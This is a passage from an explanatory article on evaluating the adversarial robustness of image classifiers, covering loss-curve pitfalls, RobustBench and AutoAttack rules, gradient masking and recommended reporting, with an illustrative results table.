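Many evaluators plot the average loss during the attack and take a smooth rise to a plateau as a sign of success. Durgule tested whether such curves are informative by running 20-step PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images of clothing. The attack targeted two small networks, one trained against perturbations of up to 0.1 and the other against perturbations of up to 0.2. Their average final cross-entropy was similar, at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35 and 68.24 percent. Durgule concludes that average loss curves don't reliably separate strong models from weak ones.

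The experiment is weaker evidence than these numbers suggest. The loss curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies were 72.98 and 75.26 percent, so we would expect similar curves.

An average loss can hide what happens to single images. If nine images have a cross-entropy of 0.01 and one has 4, the average is 0.41 and the model misclassifies the last image. If all ten have 0.41, the average is the same but every prediction is correct. Durgule found that the step at which each image first fools the model separated the networks more clearly. An evaluator can record that step and the final logit gap with almost no extra computation.

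### What leaderboards require

RobustBench accepts only defenses that have generally nonzero gradients, make predictions without randomness, and don't run an optimization loop when classifying an image. Croce and colleagues explain that defenses that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, although they make an exception for provable guarantees. The rules don't specify a loss for computing the gradients. The invented network has zero gradients on some images under cross-entropy but not under the margin loss, so whether it qualifies depends on which loss the submitter uses.

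The standard test under an L-infinity budget is the full AutoAttack. According to Pintor and colleagues, AutoAttack flags a result as potentially flawed when Square Attack leaves lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks. RobustBench aims to list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, and it also welcomes attacks designed for a particular defense, especially if AutoAttack has flagged that defense's result.

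AutoAttack added automatic checks in September 2021, including warnings about randomness and zero gradients, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* calls the randomness warning easy to miss. It adds that the version of AutoAttack recommended for randomized models contains only gradient attacks, so following the warning removes Square Attack, the only attack in the suite that could reveal masked gradients.

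### What a paper should report

A paper should list every loss its evaluation used, with the number of steps, the step-size rule, the restarts and the target classes. It should also give the worst-case robust accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly in every run. The results for the invented network could look like this, with a run of the targeted margin loss for each of the nine wrong classes added at the end.

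| Attack | Work per image | Robust accuracy alone | Worst case so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| PGD, margin | 100 steps | 38.9 | 37.4 |
| PGD, DLR | 100 steps | 39.6 | 37.1 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 45.2 | 36.7 |
| PGD, targeted margin | 9 runs of 100 steps | 35.9 | 35.2 |

The developer should report 35.2 percent, not 61.0, as the network's robust accuracy. The separate column lets a reader see that cross-entropy failed, which the worst case alone would not show. The paper should also state the number format and the typical logit gap, since a reader needs both to judge whether cross-entropy could have saturated. Publishing the attacked images lets others confirm each success without rerunning the attack.
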